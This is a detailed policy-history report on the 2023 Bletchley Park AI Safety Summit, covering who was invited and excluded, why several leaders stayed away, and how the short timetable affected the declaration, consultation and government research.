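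Starting from the White House list would have saved effort for a team with only ten weeks, although Clifford did not give this as a reason. The Biden administration had already made the contentious decision about which firms were at the frontier, and the seven it chose had publicly accepted the principle of testing. But using the list also kept the group narrow. Eight of the nine companies were American, counting DeepMind as part of Google. Canada's Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha and South Korea's Naver were left out, even though all three built large language models and had places on day one, and their governments were in Sunak's meeting. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, noted that the White House list had since grown and asked whether Britain's would too.

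Campaigners worried that they would be excluded from the second day. *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (Byline Times, 2023), published nine days before the opening, predicted that civil society would be absent from the meeting with the prime minister. A few representatives did attend. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology firms, spoke to the leaders and chief executives on 2 November. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today" and hoped that the next summits would include a broader and more diverse group.

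### The complaint about a closed door

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The organisers were Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions; and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out their case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

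They criticised the summit as "a closed door event" that concentrated on remote dangers from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The people already affected by AI, they said, had little part in it. They gave examples of present harms, such as an algorithm dismissing a worker, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and discredited forms of predictive policing. They called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited". Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation".

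The two objections are connected, because the dispute over the guest list was also a dispute over what AI safety meant. If a summit is mainly about future models that might help someone build a biological weapon, its organisers will naturally look for people who study such models. It makes sense to invite unions and human rights groups if the subject is what AI is doing to workers and tenants now.

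The summit was not quite as closed as the letter suggested. DSIT published its guest list the day after the letter came out, and the list included the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had both signed it. The White House may have helped some critics get invited. ITPro Today reported that Kamala Harris's office "played a role in ensuring civil society leaders were invited", amid concern that too many of the guests would come from industry. The outlet named three people it expected to attend: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

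This account comes from one anonymous source, and the report did not explicitly attribute those three invitations to Harris or date the intervention. But it is plausible, because Harris wanted to talk about present harms at Bletchley, and organisations connected to all three people appeared on the final list. If the account is true, a foreign government thought Britain's selection was unbalanced and got it changed.

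### The list of 31 October

Until the day before the opening, the government would not say who was coming. DSIT told Byline Times that it was "entirely normal for summits of this nature" not to confirm attendees so far ahead. That was a fair answer about individuals, whose plans change, but a weaker one about countries, since the hosts of the G7 summit in Cornwall had named their guest countries five months in advance. The opposition knew no more than the press. A week before the summit, PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported a complaint from Alex Davies-Jones, Labour's technology spokesperson, that the government had told her party too little about its plans.

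The list that DSIT published on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, named organisations and governments but no individuals, and even the countries were not quite final. New Zealand was on it but is not among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration that Computer Weekly printed, while Chile signed without having been on the list. The UK government's own record of the countries represented also includes Chile and not New Zealand. The total stayed at 28, including Britain. Eight days before DSIT published its list, UKTN had expected South Africa to attend, but the country was on neither list. The British government did not explain any of these changes.

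### Counting the guests

On 8 November, Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, told DSIT's Emran Mian that some organisations had felt left out or had not been invited. Mian answered that some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone". He said it had described a split between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies and technical organisations worried about existential risks, and that in his experience "that dichotomy was massively oversold". In his view, the published list did not favour groups interested in only one kind of risk.

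This can be checked by counting the entries on that list. The table groups them by where each body is based and leaves out the seven multilateral organisations and the British government.

| Home | Governments | Academic and civil society bodies | Industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | – | 13 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 22 | 21 |
| Canada | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 8 | 2 | 3 |
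| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 46 | 40 |

The nationality of some entries is debatable, but this doesn't change the broad pattern. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 20 American industry bodies, not 21. Hugging Face, which has French founders and a head office in New York, could be classed as French or American. This report counts Google DeepMind as British.

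Mian was right on the narrow point. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology work mostly on how AI affects people now, while the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center concentrate on extreme risks from advanced systems. Roughly equal numbers of each kind of group were invited. Companies did not outnumber all the other invitees combined, although 17 of the 46 academic and civil society bodies were universities or parts of them, and several others were academies, research laboratories or funders.

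A joint statement by 12 of the civil society participants, published as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, is better evidence for Mian's view. The participants asked governments to deal with harms from existing systems as well as future ones. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. It evidently did not see itself as opposed to the other signatories.

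But Butler had asked about organisations that were left out, and Mian's answer was mostly about the views of those that got in. The list includes no trade unions, and Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the three organisers of the open letter are also missing. The 12 participants made the same point, and their complaint is hard to dismiss as resentment because they had places themselves. They wrote that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, so their own statement gave "the perspectives of a limited few". Givens's organisation, Raji and Nelson all signed it.

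The geography of the list also counts against the organisers. Of the 27 visiting governments, 17 came from outside Europe and North America. Only six of the 46 academic and civil society bodies and six of the 40 industry organisations did. Britain had invited a fairly global set of ministers to meet experts who were overwhelmingly American and British.

### Lack of time or deliberate choice

Lack of time cannot explain the absence of the unions. The TUC is based in London, and inviting it would have taken little more than an email. All three organisers of the open letter were due to speak at a forum on AI and society in London on 31 October, the day before the summit opened about an hour away. According to the UK government, Donelan had held a round table with civil society groups in the last week of August, before formal talks with other countries began. Officials therefore knew that these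 groups were interested and had two months to invite them.

The summit's scope is a better explanation. In DSIT's introduction, the government argued that bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs mattered but that other international processes could best deal with them. On this view, a union's main concerns fell outside the summit. But the organisers did not apply the principle consistently, and they included some subjects that a trade unionist could have spoken about. One of the four opening round tables on day one covered frontier AI's effects on society, including bias and inequality. Clifford told MPs that government researchers had prepared a demonstration for the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class.

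The organisers also deliberately chose the companies and allies for Sunak's meeting, as well as the six EU members. They settled most of these arrangements by September or mid-October and did not change them afterwards.

Haste is a more convincing explanation for where the experts came from. The FCDO has embassies that can deliver an invitation to a minister almost anywhere, but DSIT had no comparable network for finding a good research group in Nairobi or Jakarta. Officials in a hurry tend to ask people they already know. The list includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford chaired, and the Blavatnik School of Government, where Black had his fellowship. Both had a reasonable claim to a place, but their inclusion suggests that the organisers were looking among institutions they knew. A group in Africa or Asia invited in mid-September would also have had only six weeks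 to arrange visas and find the money for travel.

More time might not have been enough to correct this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) uses "Global Majority" broadly for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and criticises the "glaring absence" of their leadership from international meetings on AI. It groups together the meetings led by Britain, South Korea and France. The criticism is about who runs such meetings, and a host can't change that just by sending invitations earlier.

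DSIT published only the names of those who had accepted, so the list of invitations is missing from the evidence. Haste would be largely to blame if officials had approached a dozen African research groups in September and most had been unable to come, but the selection would be at fault if they had approached only two. In November 2023 a parliamentarian asked for both the invitation and attendance lists. In a written answer on 28 November, the technology minister Saqib Bhatti referred the questioner to the list of organisations and did not mention the invitations.

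Andrew Western, a Labour MP, then asked for the names of the people who had attended. Bhatti answered on 24 January 2024 that a more detailed list would appear "in due course", and that officials were meanwhile following procedures to comply with data protection law. Having about 150 people to contact was a reasonable excuse for a delay of some weeks, but no fuller list seems to have followed. In April 2026 the government's page was still dated 31 October 2023 and named no individuals.

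## Which leaders came, and why Biden, Macron and Scholz did not

DSIT's list of 31 October named no individuals, so the public learned gradually which leaders were coming, mostly from other governments and anonymous officials. Leaders' attendance mattered mainly for the meeting that Sunak chaired on 2 November, since ministers could represent their countries at the rest of the summit.

### Two weeks of doubt

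The first public sign that leaders might stay away came on 17 October, 15 days before the opening, when the BBC reported that Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, might decline his invitation and that others might follow. Sunak's spokesman replied that Downing Street was "confident" of bringing together the right people and that other countries would have to announce their own attendance, according to LBC's *No 10 insists it is ‘confident’ in AI summit* (2023). This is normal diplomatic practice, but it meant Downing Street could not rebut unfavourable reports by naming a leader who had accepted.

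Four days later, Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that Scholz and Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, would join Joe Biden in staying away. Emmanuel Macron of France and Fumio Kishida of Japan had not decided. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader besides Sunak who had signed up. Bloomberg's sources, who asked for anonymity because the plans were not final, were right about all three refusals.

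The same people said that the war in Gaza, which had begun two weeks earlier, was disrupting other plans. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had been due to attend but now probably would not. It was also unclear whether Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, would attend. Company bosses had been slow to commit too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been invited but had not confirmed.

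On 23 October UKTN still thought Macron was likely to come. By 26 October that was hard to believe, because *Emmanuel Macron to visit Uzbekistan* (2023), on the Uzbek news site Kun.uz, had reported his upcoming trip to Central Asia. British reporters seem not to have made the connection, since four days later they were still describing his attendance at Bletchley as merely unlikely.

Also on 26 October, the White House confirmed that Vice President Kamala Harris would represent the United States (*Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen*, 2023, reproduced by the American Presidency Project). Von der Leyen had still not confirmed her attendance. In an article for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill wrote that day that winning over world leaders had "been difficult" (*Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, 2023).

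British officials almost certainly knew Harris was coming before the public did. On 25 October the transport ministry made flight restrictions for an unnamed guest, and Harris's schedule for 2 November followed the same route, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023), the dispatches of a reporter travelling with her on behalf of the wider press. The public record of these two weeks therefore understates what the organisers knew, though they were probably only days ahead of it.

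On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, journalists asked Sunak's spokesperson whether other leaders were snubbing him. The reply was "No, not at all", according to *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* in the Guernsey Press. The spokesperson said Britain had assembled the right experts, businesses "and indeed world leaders and representatives", but named none of them and declined to discuss the invitation lists.

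By the next evening, the Jersey Evening Post's *Kamala Harris arrives in the UK ahead of AI safety summit* (2023) was reporting Macron's absence as a fact, while Trudeau and Scholz were "believed to be unlikely" to appear. Canada had already announced its minister by then. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023), published just after midnight on the opening day, used the same wording.

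Some governments announced their leaders' participation even later. The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023) reported that the office of Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president, said on 1 November that he would take part by video. Singapore announced on 2 November that its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, would appear by video that day. A government may keep a leader's travel quiet for security reasons, but that hardly applies to a video call from his own capital, so these appearances may well have been arranged late.

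### Who represented whom

The table covers the G7, the EU, the United Nations and the other guests whose level of representation drew attention.

| Country or body | Leader | Did the leader take part? | Who else represented it | What became public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak | Yes, as host | Michelle Donelan and other ministers | Sunak announced the summit on 7 June |
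| United States | Joe Biden | No | Kamala Harris, vice president | Absence reported by 21 October; Harris confirmed on 26 October |
| Canada | Justin Trudeau | No | François-Philippe Champagne, industry minister | Absence reported on 21 October; Champagne announced on 30 October |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | No | Bruno Le Maire, finance minister | Undecided on 21 October; absence reported as fact on 31 October |
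| Germany | Olaf Scholz | No | Robert Habeck, vice-chancellor; Volker Wissing, digital minister | Possible refusal reported on 17 October; absence reported on 21 October |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Yes, in person | Adolfo Urso, business minister | Signed up by 21 October |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida | By video | Takuo Komori, a parliamentary vice-minister | Undecided on 21 October; took part on 2 November |
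| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen | Yes, in person | – | In doubt on 21 and 26 October; expected by 1 November |
| United Nations | António Guterres | Yes, in person | – | UN on the list of 31 October; Guterres photographed there on 2 November |
| China | Xi Jinping | No | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Plan to send delegates reported on 21 October |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol | By video | – | Announced on 1 November |
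| Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong | By video | Josephine Teo, information minister | Announced on 2 November |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | No | Richard Marles, deputy prime minister; Ed Husic, science minister | Marles photographed there on 2 November |
| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu | No | A government delegation | Attendance reported as unlikely on 21 October |

Six of the eleven participants in Sunak's meeting, counting Britain and the EU, were represented by their own leaders. Sunak, Meloni and von der Leyen attended in person, and Kishida, Yoon and Lee joined by video. The United States, Germany and Australia sent the leader's deputy, while France and Canada sent ministers. Only three of the seven G7 leaders took part, two in person, including Sunak as host, and one by video. Meloni is the only visiting national leader Green names among those who posed with Sunak at the door of the mansion.

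Germany's arrangements are the best documented because members of its parliament, the Bundestag, asked about them. An economics ministry representative told the Bundestag's digital committee that Habeck sat in Sunak's meeting on Scholz's behalf (*Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023). Wissing attended on day one and sent a senior official, Benjamin Brake, to the ministers' meeting on day two.

Japan's prime minister, Kishida, spoke to the leaders by video and was represented at Bletchley by a fairly junior official, Komori Takuo. Komori joined the ministerial meeting and described a translation app built by a Japanese research institute, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). Singapore's prime minister, Lee, also joined by video, although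 his minister was already in Britain, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Bloomberg's sources had promised that every invited country would send "senior representatives". That description fit Harris and Habeck but was generous for Komori, and perhaps for China's vice-minister.

Xi also did not attend. Reports in late October suggested that Britain had upgraded its invitation to China from a more junior figure to Xi himself, but Downing Street declined to comment. The organisers had not given China a place in the leaders' meeting, so if the reports were correct, the invitation may have been a courtesy that neither side expected him to accept.

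### Where the absent leaders were

Biden spent 2 November in Washington. He met President Gabriel Boric of Chile, as announced in the White House's *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on the Bilateral Meeting* (2023), and the president of the Dominican Republic. The next day he hosted leaders from across the Americas at the first summit of a regional economic partnership. PBS's *Biden pushes for more U.S.-Latin America trade, seeking to lessen Chinese influence* (2023), a report by AP, traces the summit to an announcement made the year before.

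Trudeau, one of those leaders, announced that he would travel to Washington on 3 November (Prime Minister of Canada, 2023). A trip to Bletchley the day before would have been tiring but possible, since he would have gained hours flying west.

Macron was in Central Asia on both days of the summit. He arrived in Kazakhstan on 1 November. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and France Strengthen Bilateral Relations Following Macron's Official Visit* (2023) calls the trip his first official visit. That day he took questions from university students in Astana, according to the French record of his remarks, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République* (2023). He then travelled to Samarkand. The President of Uzbekistan's *French President to Pay an Official Visit to Uzbekistan* (2023) dates that visit to 1 and 2 November. According to Kun.uz, he was the second French president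 to visit the country, after François Mitterrand in 1994.

Scholz spent the days just before the summit in Africa. *German Chancellor Olaf Scholz to visit Nigeria* (Ojeme, 2023) dates his Nigerian visit to 29 and 30 October. He ended the trip in Ghana, where he visited a peacekeeping training centre before flying home, according to Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 44/2023* (2023). The trip does not by itself explain his absence on 2 November.

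These diaries show where the leaders were, but not why they didn't come. The White House named Harris without explaining Biden's absence, and the British reports of Macron's absence gave no reason. Only Germany came close to explaining. In January 2024 its government told members of parliament that it had chosen Habeck and Wissing after internal consultation, taking account of "responsibilities and schedules". This answer, in the Bundestag's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, is only indirect evidence, because the members had asked how Germany picked its delegation, not why Scholz was missing from it.

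Knowing which engagement was arranged first would help explain these absences. If the White House had fixed 3 November for its own summit before the British announced their dates on 24 August, Britain had picked a week in which Biden and Trudeau were already busy. If the White House chose the date later, the Americans knew about the clash and accepted it. The same question applies to Macron. Planning for his official visit to two countries was probably well advanced by 21 October, when he was supposedly still undecided, because a trip like that, with business forums attached, normally takes more than ten days to arrange. Either the sources were out of date or his office was keeping Bletchley open as a fallback.

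### Short notice

Short notice may explain the absences. The British gave 69 days' notice of the exact dates, and a president's diary for early November is usually crowded by late August. The German reference to schedules fits this explanation, and so do the engagements of Biden, Macron and Trudeau. The video appearances of Kishida, Yoon and Lee also fit, if they wanted to take part but could not free three days for a trip to England.

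But Biden, Macron and Scholz had more warning than that figure suggests. The Biden administration had known of the summit since June, when it agreed to attend "at a high level", and it met that commitment by sending the vice president. Britain had invited France and Germany by 7 September, eight weeks before the leaders' meeting. Meloni and von der Leyen had no more time than Scholz, yet both came, even though von der Leyen was also dealing with a war.

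A full diary also partly reflects a leader's priorities. Leaders do cancel engagements for events that matter more to them, and their staff know which events those are. Short notice probably made it easier to decline and less awkward to send a deputy. It may have been the deciding factor for Biden, Macron or Scholz, but this is conjecture, though among the better-supported guesses.

A clash of engagements explains why a leader did not travel better than it explains why he did not join by video link. Sunak's first session with the leaders was due to start at 12:30 p.m., which was 9:30 p.m. in Tokyo and Seoul and 8:30 a.m. in Washington. Biden could have spoken for five minutes before his first visitor arrived, and Scholz could have done so after lunch. Perhaps Britain offered the link only to leaders who asked for it, or perhaps the American and German governments saw no need for it with a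 deputy in the room.

### The war in Gaza

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the war affected the plans of Netanyahu, who did not come, and von der Leyen, who did. Any effect on Biden, Macron and Scholz is conjecture. Lynch (2023), in *Elon Musk joins global leaders gathering in UK*, observed that the conflict had "fixed the attention of world leaders" since Sunak announced the summit. But the absent leaders were conducting other diplomacy that week, on trade with Latin America, security in West Africa and relations with Central Asia. One of them went to Samarkand, so the crisis was not keeping him at home.

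The war may even have given some guests a reason to attend. Meeting Guterres was a "priority" for Harris as she prepared for the trip, according to Green. The two spent about 20 minutes between sessions discussing aid to Gaza and other crises.

### France's own event

Some observers suspected rivalry. UKTN had written that France was "lining up an AI summit of its own" for November, but this was a business conference, not a meeting of governments. Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, was holding it at Station F, a Paris campus for start-ups, with sponsorship from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Finextra's *AI race heats up between France and UK* gives the date as 17 November, more than two weeks after Bletchley, so the conference gave Macron no reason to be away on 2 November.

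A wider rivalry over ideas is a more plausible explanation. France preferred to talk about openness and innovation, and *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes how it gave less priority to the dangers of frontier AI when its turn came to host a summit. That emphasis was visible in July 2024 and may already have existed the previous autumn. But France sent its finance minister to Bletchley, signed the declaration and offered to host a later summit, which would be odd if it wanted Britain's project to fail. Its actions would fit better with Macron thinking that the subject was important but that he didn't need to attend the British summit himself.

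### Domestic business

Macron was abroad and Biden was receiving foreign leaders. There is little evidence of why Scholz did not attend. The German government did not say what was on his schedule or whether his commitments were in Germany. A domestic engagement may have kept him in Berlin on 2 November.

### Doubts about Britain's role

Gill questioned whether Britain could lead on AI when the United States, the EU and China were all larger players, and whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the stature to convene world leaders. In *European conference + Digital product passport + AI tests*, a briefing for European readers, Table.Media asked what the British could add when the UN, the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU were already working on international rules. The G7 governments had just agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, so the governments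 of four of the absent leaders had dealt with part of the subject in a forum they already belonged to.

Nobody has shown that these doubts led any particular leader to decline. If the US or German government had held them strongly, it might also have sent a junior delegation. But Germany sent its vice-chancellor, who flew in on a government aircraft with a party of 12 for the second day and stayed to meet two British ministers on 3 November. It is easier to believe a milder version, that governments thought the summit important enough to send a deputy but not the leader.

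### A format that suited ministers

Heads of government had little to attend at the summit, and nothing on day one. Green's timings show that Harris was the last of the leaders to arrive on day two, at 11:54 am. She had two sessions to attend, and her motorcade left at 4:57 pm. She had planned to fly back to Stansted in 25 minutes but travelled by road in heavy rain and wind, which took nearly two hours. A leader coming from North America therefore had to cross the Atlantic twice for about five hours on the site.

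Officials had also already negotiated the declaration, so leaders had no deadlock among their envoys to break, which is when they are most useful at a summit. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, according to Bloomberg, and the government published the declaration on the first day, before Sunak's meeting began.

The format is documented, but its influence on the three leaders is again inference. Unlike the other accounts, it explains why so many governments independently chose the same compromise of sending a senior substitute. It can't be the full explanation, because six leaders did think the meeting worth their time, with three of them joining from their own offices.

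Leaders probably stayed away because they had short notice and competing engagements, the programme made it acceptable to send a deputy, and each refusal made the next less awkward. The BBC had anticipated such a chain of refusals in its report of 17 October, and four days later Trudeau was on the list of absentees. Only his staff could say whether Scholz's decision influenced him or his flight to Washington conflicted with the summit.

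### Whether it mattered who turned up

Anand Menon, director of the British research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was about Sunak appearing as a world leader and Britain setting the agenda, "so it does matter who turns up". He added that the real decisions on AI would come in meetings with the United States and the EU, because the British market was too small to give the country that kind of influence.

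In the same article, the government replied that "representation will vary by country" and that it was confident "the right people will be there". On this view, the summit needed people who understood the subject and could speak for their governments, and a vice president or an economics minister might do that better than a leader relying on a briefing.

Menon and the government judged the summit by different standards, and each had a point. The absences weakened it as a display of Sunak's standing. LBC reported on the opening day that much attention had gone to whom the government could get to attend, and Sunak's spokesmen spent the last fortnight before the summit answering questions about absentees when they would rather have talked about AI. Menon's second argument, about the small size of Britain's market, depends less on attendance, because Biden's presence would not have made that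 market any larger.

The leaders' absence seems to have done little harm to the summit as a working meeting. Daniela Brönstrup, the German official who prepared Habeck's visit, told the Bundestag's digital committee that she had rarely seen such intensive discussion of substance at that level. Habeck raised the subject of open-source models, whose openness he saw as both a strength and a security risk, and the scientists present disagreed sharply about it. German officials had reason to praise a trip they had just taken at public expense, but their account is specific, and Perrigo's (2023) report for *Time*, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quotes delegates from outside government who also found the discussions useful.

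### What the absences changed

The absences did not change the declaration. Every absent leader's government signed it, including that of Chile, whose president was at the White House on 2 November. The European Union had done much of the negotiating for its members beforehand, according to a junior minister who briefed the Bundestag's committee. The text would already have been finished if Scholz or Macron had attended.

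The second day's main result, an understanding that governments would help to test new models before release, also survived. It lacked detail. Perrigo pointed out that three leading companies had already promised Britain early access to their models in June, and that Sunak did not explain what was new. Biden's personal backing might have made the understanding firmer, since most of the companies were American. But three days earlier he had signed an executive order on AI that required companies to report safety test results to his government, which was a stronger instrument than anything he could have agreed at Bletchley. The following May, leaders including those of the United States, France, Germany and Canada acknowledged the outcome of the Bletchley session in a joint statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024).

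The United States also had influence at the summit without Biden there. According to Green, Harris told reporters as she left that the United States had been especially effective in getting civil society included. Her remark supports the earlier anonymous claim that her office had intervened over the guest list. She pressed the leaders to consider the "full spectrum" of risks, including harms that AI was already causing.

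The absences mostly deprived Sunak of private talks and public appearances with the missing leaders. He met privately with von der Leyen on the second morning, as recorded in the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023), but had no such chance with the American, French, German or Canadian leader. In the official photograph, Harris was at the front and centre of a group of 23 politicians and technology executives, including Altman.

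The United States also took some of the publicity. On day one, while ministers met at Bletchley, Harris gave a speech in London announcing an American AI safety institute, less than a week after Sunak had announced a British one. Perrigo wrote that the American announcements threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead. Cleverly told him that the effort was "about sharing", not hoarding. Biden's attendance would not obviously have helped, because he would have brought the same executive order and institute, along with a larger press corps.

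## What the short timetable cost in preparation and what speed gained

In late October, while Downing Street was answering questions about leaders who would not attend, DSIT officials were still preparing the summit's content. They had to write a programme, commission research, consult people who were not invited, and agree a declaration with 27 other governments and the EU. Formal talks began in the week of 4 September, and most of the publicly visible work came in the last three weeks.

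| Work | Date (2023) | Days before opening |
|---|---|---|
| Donelan opens formal talks | 4 September | 58 |
| DSIT hires the firm Faculty for safety research | 5 September | 57 |
| Clifford takes questions from the public on X | 2 October | 30 |
| Alan Turing Institute event | 11 October | 21 |
| British Academy event | 12 October | 20 |
| DSIT publishes the programme; date on the draft declaration | 16 October | 16 |
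| techUK event | 17 October | 15 |
| Royal Society event; discussion paper comes out; target for the declaration's final wording | 25 October | 7 |
| DSIT's summary of the consultation | 31 October | 1 |

The declaration took six weeks to reach a full draft. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a version dated 16 October and a plan to settle the wording by 25 October, which left nine days for final comments. The draft's starkest sentence referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the models' "most dangerous capabilities". The published text changed "significant" to "serious" and "most dangerous" to "most significant", and kept the rest of the sentence the same.

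Diplomats had probably agreed most of the text by mid-October. British ministers and senior officials had spent a lot of time on it. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the new name for Hogarth's research unit, reported that they had dealt with more than 30 countries since June. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the British team spoke to the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly, then daily. More time might have produced a more detailed declaration, but Clifford linked its "relatively high-level" wording to the differences between China and the West, which a few more months would not have removed.

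### Consultation after the programme

DSIT's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised that the results of four official events would "feed directly into the Summit planning". DSIT's partners for these events were the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. But DSIT published the programme, including the subjects of all eight round tables, when only two of the events had taken place.

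The Royal Society's event suffered most from the short timetable. It covered the safety risks of AI across the scientific disciplines. It could have been very useful for a paper on those risks, but it took place on the day the paper came out, which was also the day officials hoped to finish the declaration.

DSIT counted 24 consultation events in all, with ministers at most of them, and said it had heard from hundreds of people and organisations. Its summary is hard to use as evidence because officials included points that only one participant had made, without asking for supporting evidence or testing whether the others agreed. One of the main themes was that governments needed a single assessment of the evidence on AI risk, which sounds like the scientific report that the summit later commissioned. But British officials had already proposed that report in documents that Bloomberg saw by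 19 October, so at least some of the events came too late to have suggested it.

Informal comments over the summer may have had more influence. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* that the original plan was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said the government had widened it after feedback to include subjects such as misinformation and its effect on democracy.

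The delay in holding the four events would have been easy to avoid with more time, and perhaps even without it. DSIT had fixed the date of the summit by 24 August and could have tried to hold the events in September, so some of the delay came from the order in which officials did things.

### Research to a deadline

Delegates had a week to read the discussion paper, but it was more carefully prepared than that suggests. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner worried about extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about inflated claims for AI.

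Civil servants had also started part of the work before there was a summit to prepare for. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, gathered material between April and September for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). In it, the office thanked more than 50 experts for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines", and warned that the paper had not done justice to some important considerations. Many of the paper's references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Officials attributed this to the speed of the field, which is fair, since AI researchers routinely cite preprints whatever their deadline.

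The Taskforce's own research was more seriously rushed. In June 2023 DSIT had one full-time researcher on frontier AI, with three years' experience. The team's combined experience reached 50 years by early September and 150 years by 30 October. Much of the team had therefore been in government for less than two months when the Taskforce presented its first results at Bletchley, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

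Emran Mian told the committee that much of this work had not been peer reviewed and that the researchers knew it fell short of the scientific standard they wanted. These shortcomings matter less in a demonstration meant to start a conversation than in a finding that a government might act on. But few of the ministers in the room could have judged whether a result was sound. Dawn Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, and Mian said he would come back with an answer.

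DSIT bought some research from Faculty, the British AI firm whose executive had welcomed the summit in June. Contracts Finder (2023) lists a £487,325 contract for "AI Safety Research Services" that ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit closed. DSIT made a direct award, and the only reason it gave in the notice was "a unique capability Faculty have".

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Research Services* justifies the lack of competition on the legal ground that only Faculty could supply the work "owing to technical reasons", and does not cite the deadline. The department does not describe the capability it needed, so an outsider can't check that claim. In January 2024, after the summit, Faculty received another direct award, worth £1,054,475 (Contracts Finder, 2024). It covered three months' research for the AI Safety Institute, the permanent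 body that replaced the Taskforce, on subjects including "jailbreaking", or getting round a model's safety rules. This second award suggests that urgency was not the main reason for giving Faculty work without competition.

### A summit before a policy

Some critics thought Britain was not ready to host the summit, however well officials prepared it. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote on 26 October that Sunak was arguably trying to run before he could walk. Gill asked how Britain could lead the development of a global position on AI when it had not finished working out its own.

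The British government had outlined a position in a white paper in March 2023. It proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data, and to give them common principles. It had asked for comments on the proposal but had not yet responded to them. The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's legislative programme, did not include an AI bill, although the Commons committee had recommended a narrow one.

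The gap was plain at the committee's hearing the next day. Greg Clark, the chair, asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the powers it needed. Clark thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none of the country's regulators needed a change to its powers, and pointed out that the United States was already drafting detailed instructions for its agencies. Mian replied that ministers had not seen evidence of missing powers and would keep the matter under review.

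In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), DSIT promised to respond to the white paper by the end of the year. The response came out in February 2024, still without a bill. Had Britain waited for it before holding the summit, it would have arrived with a finished document but much the same policy, because it had chosen to leave AI to existing regulators. Clifford also distinguished regulating AI in general from testing the most powerful models. Testing was the main business of the leaders' meeting, and Britain had more to offer there because it had already hired a team to do it.

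Gill suspected that the rush was political and that Sunak might have decided AI was his best chance of a legacy. Gill also doubted that a "narrowly focussed and hastily organised" summit could do much to produce a co-ordinated response.

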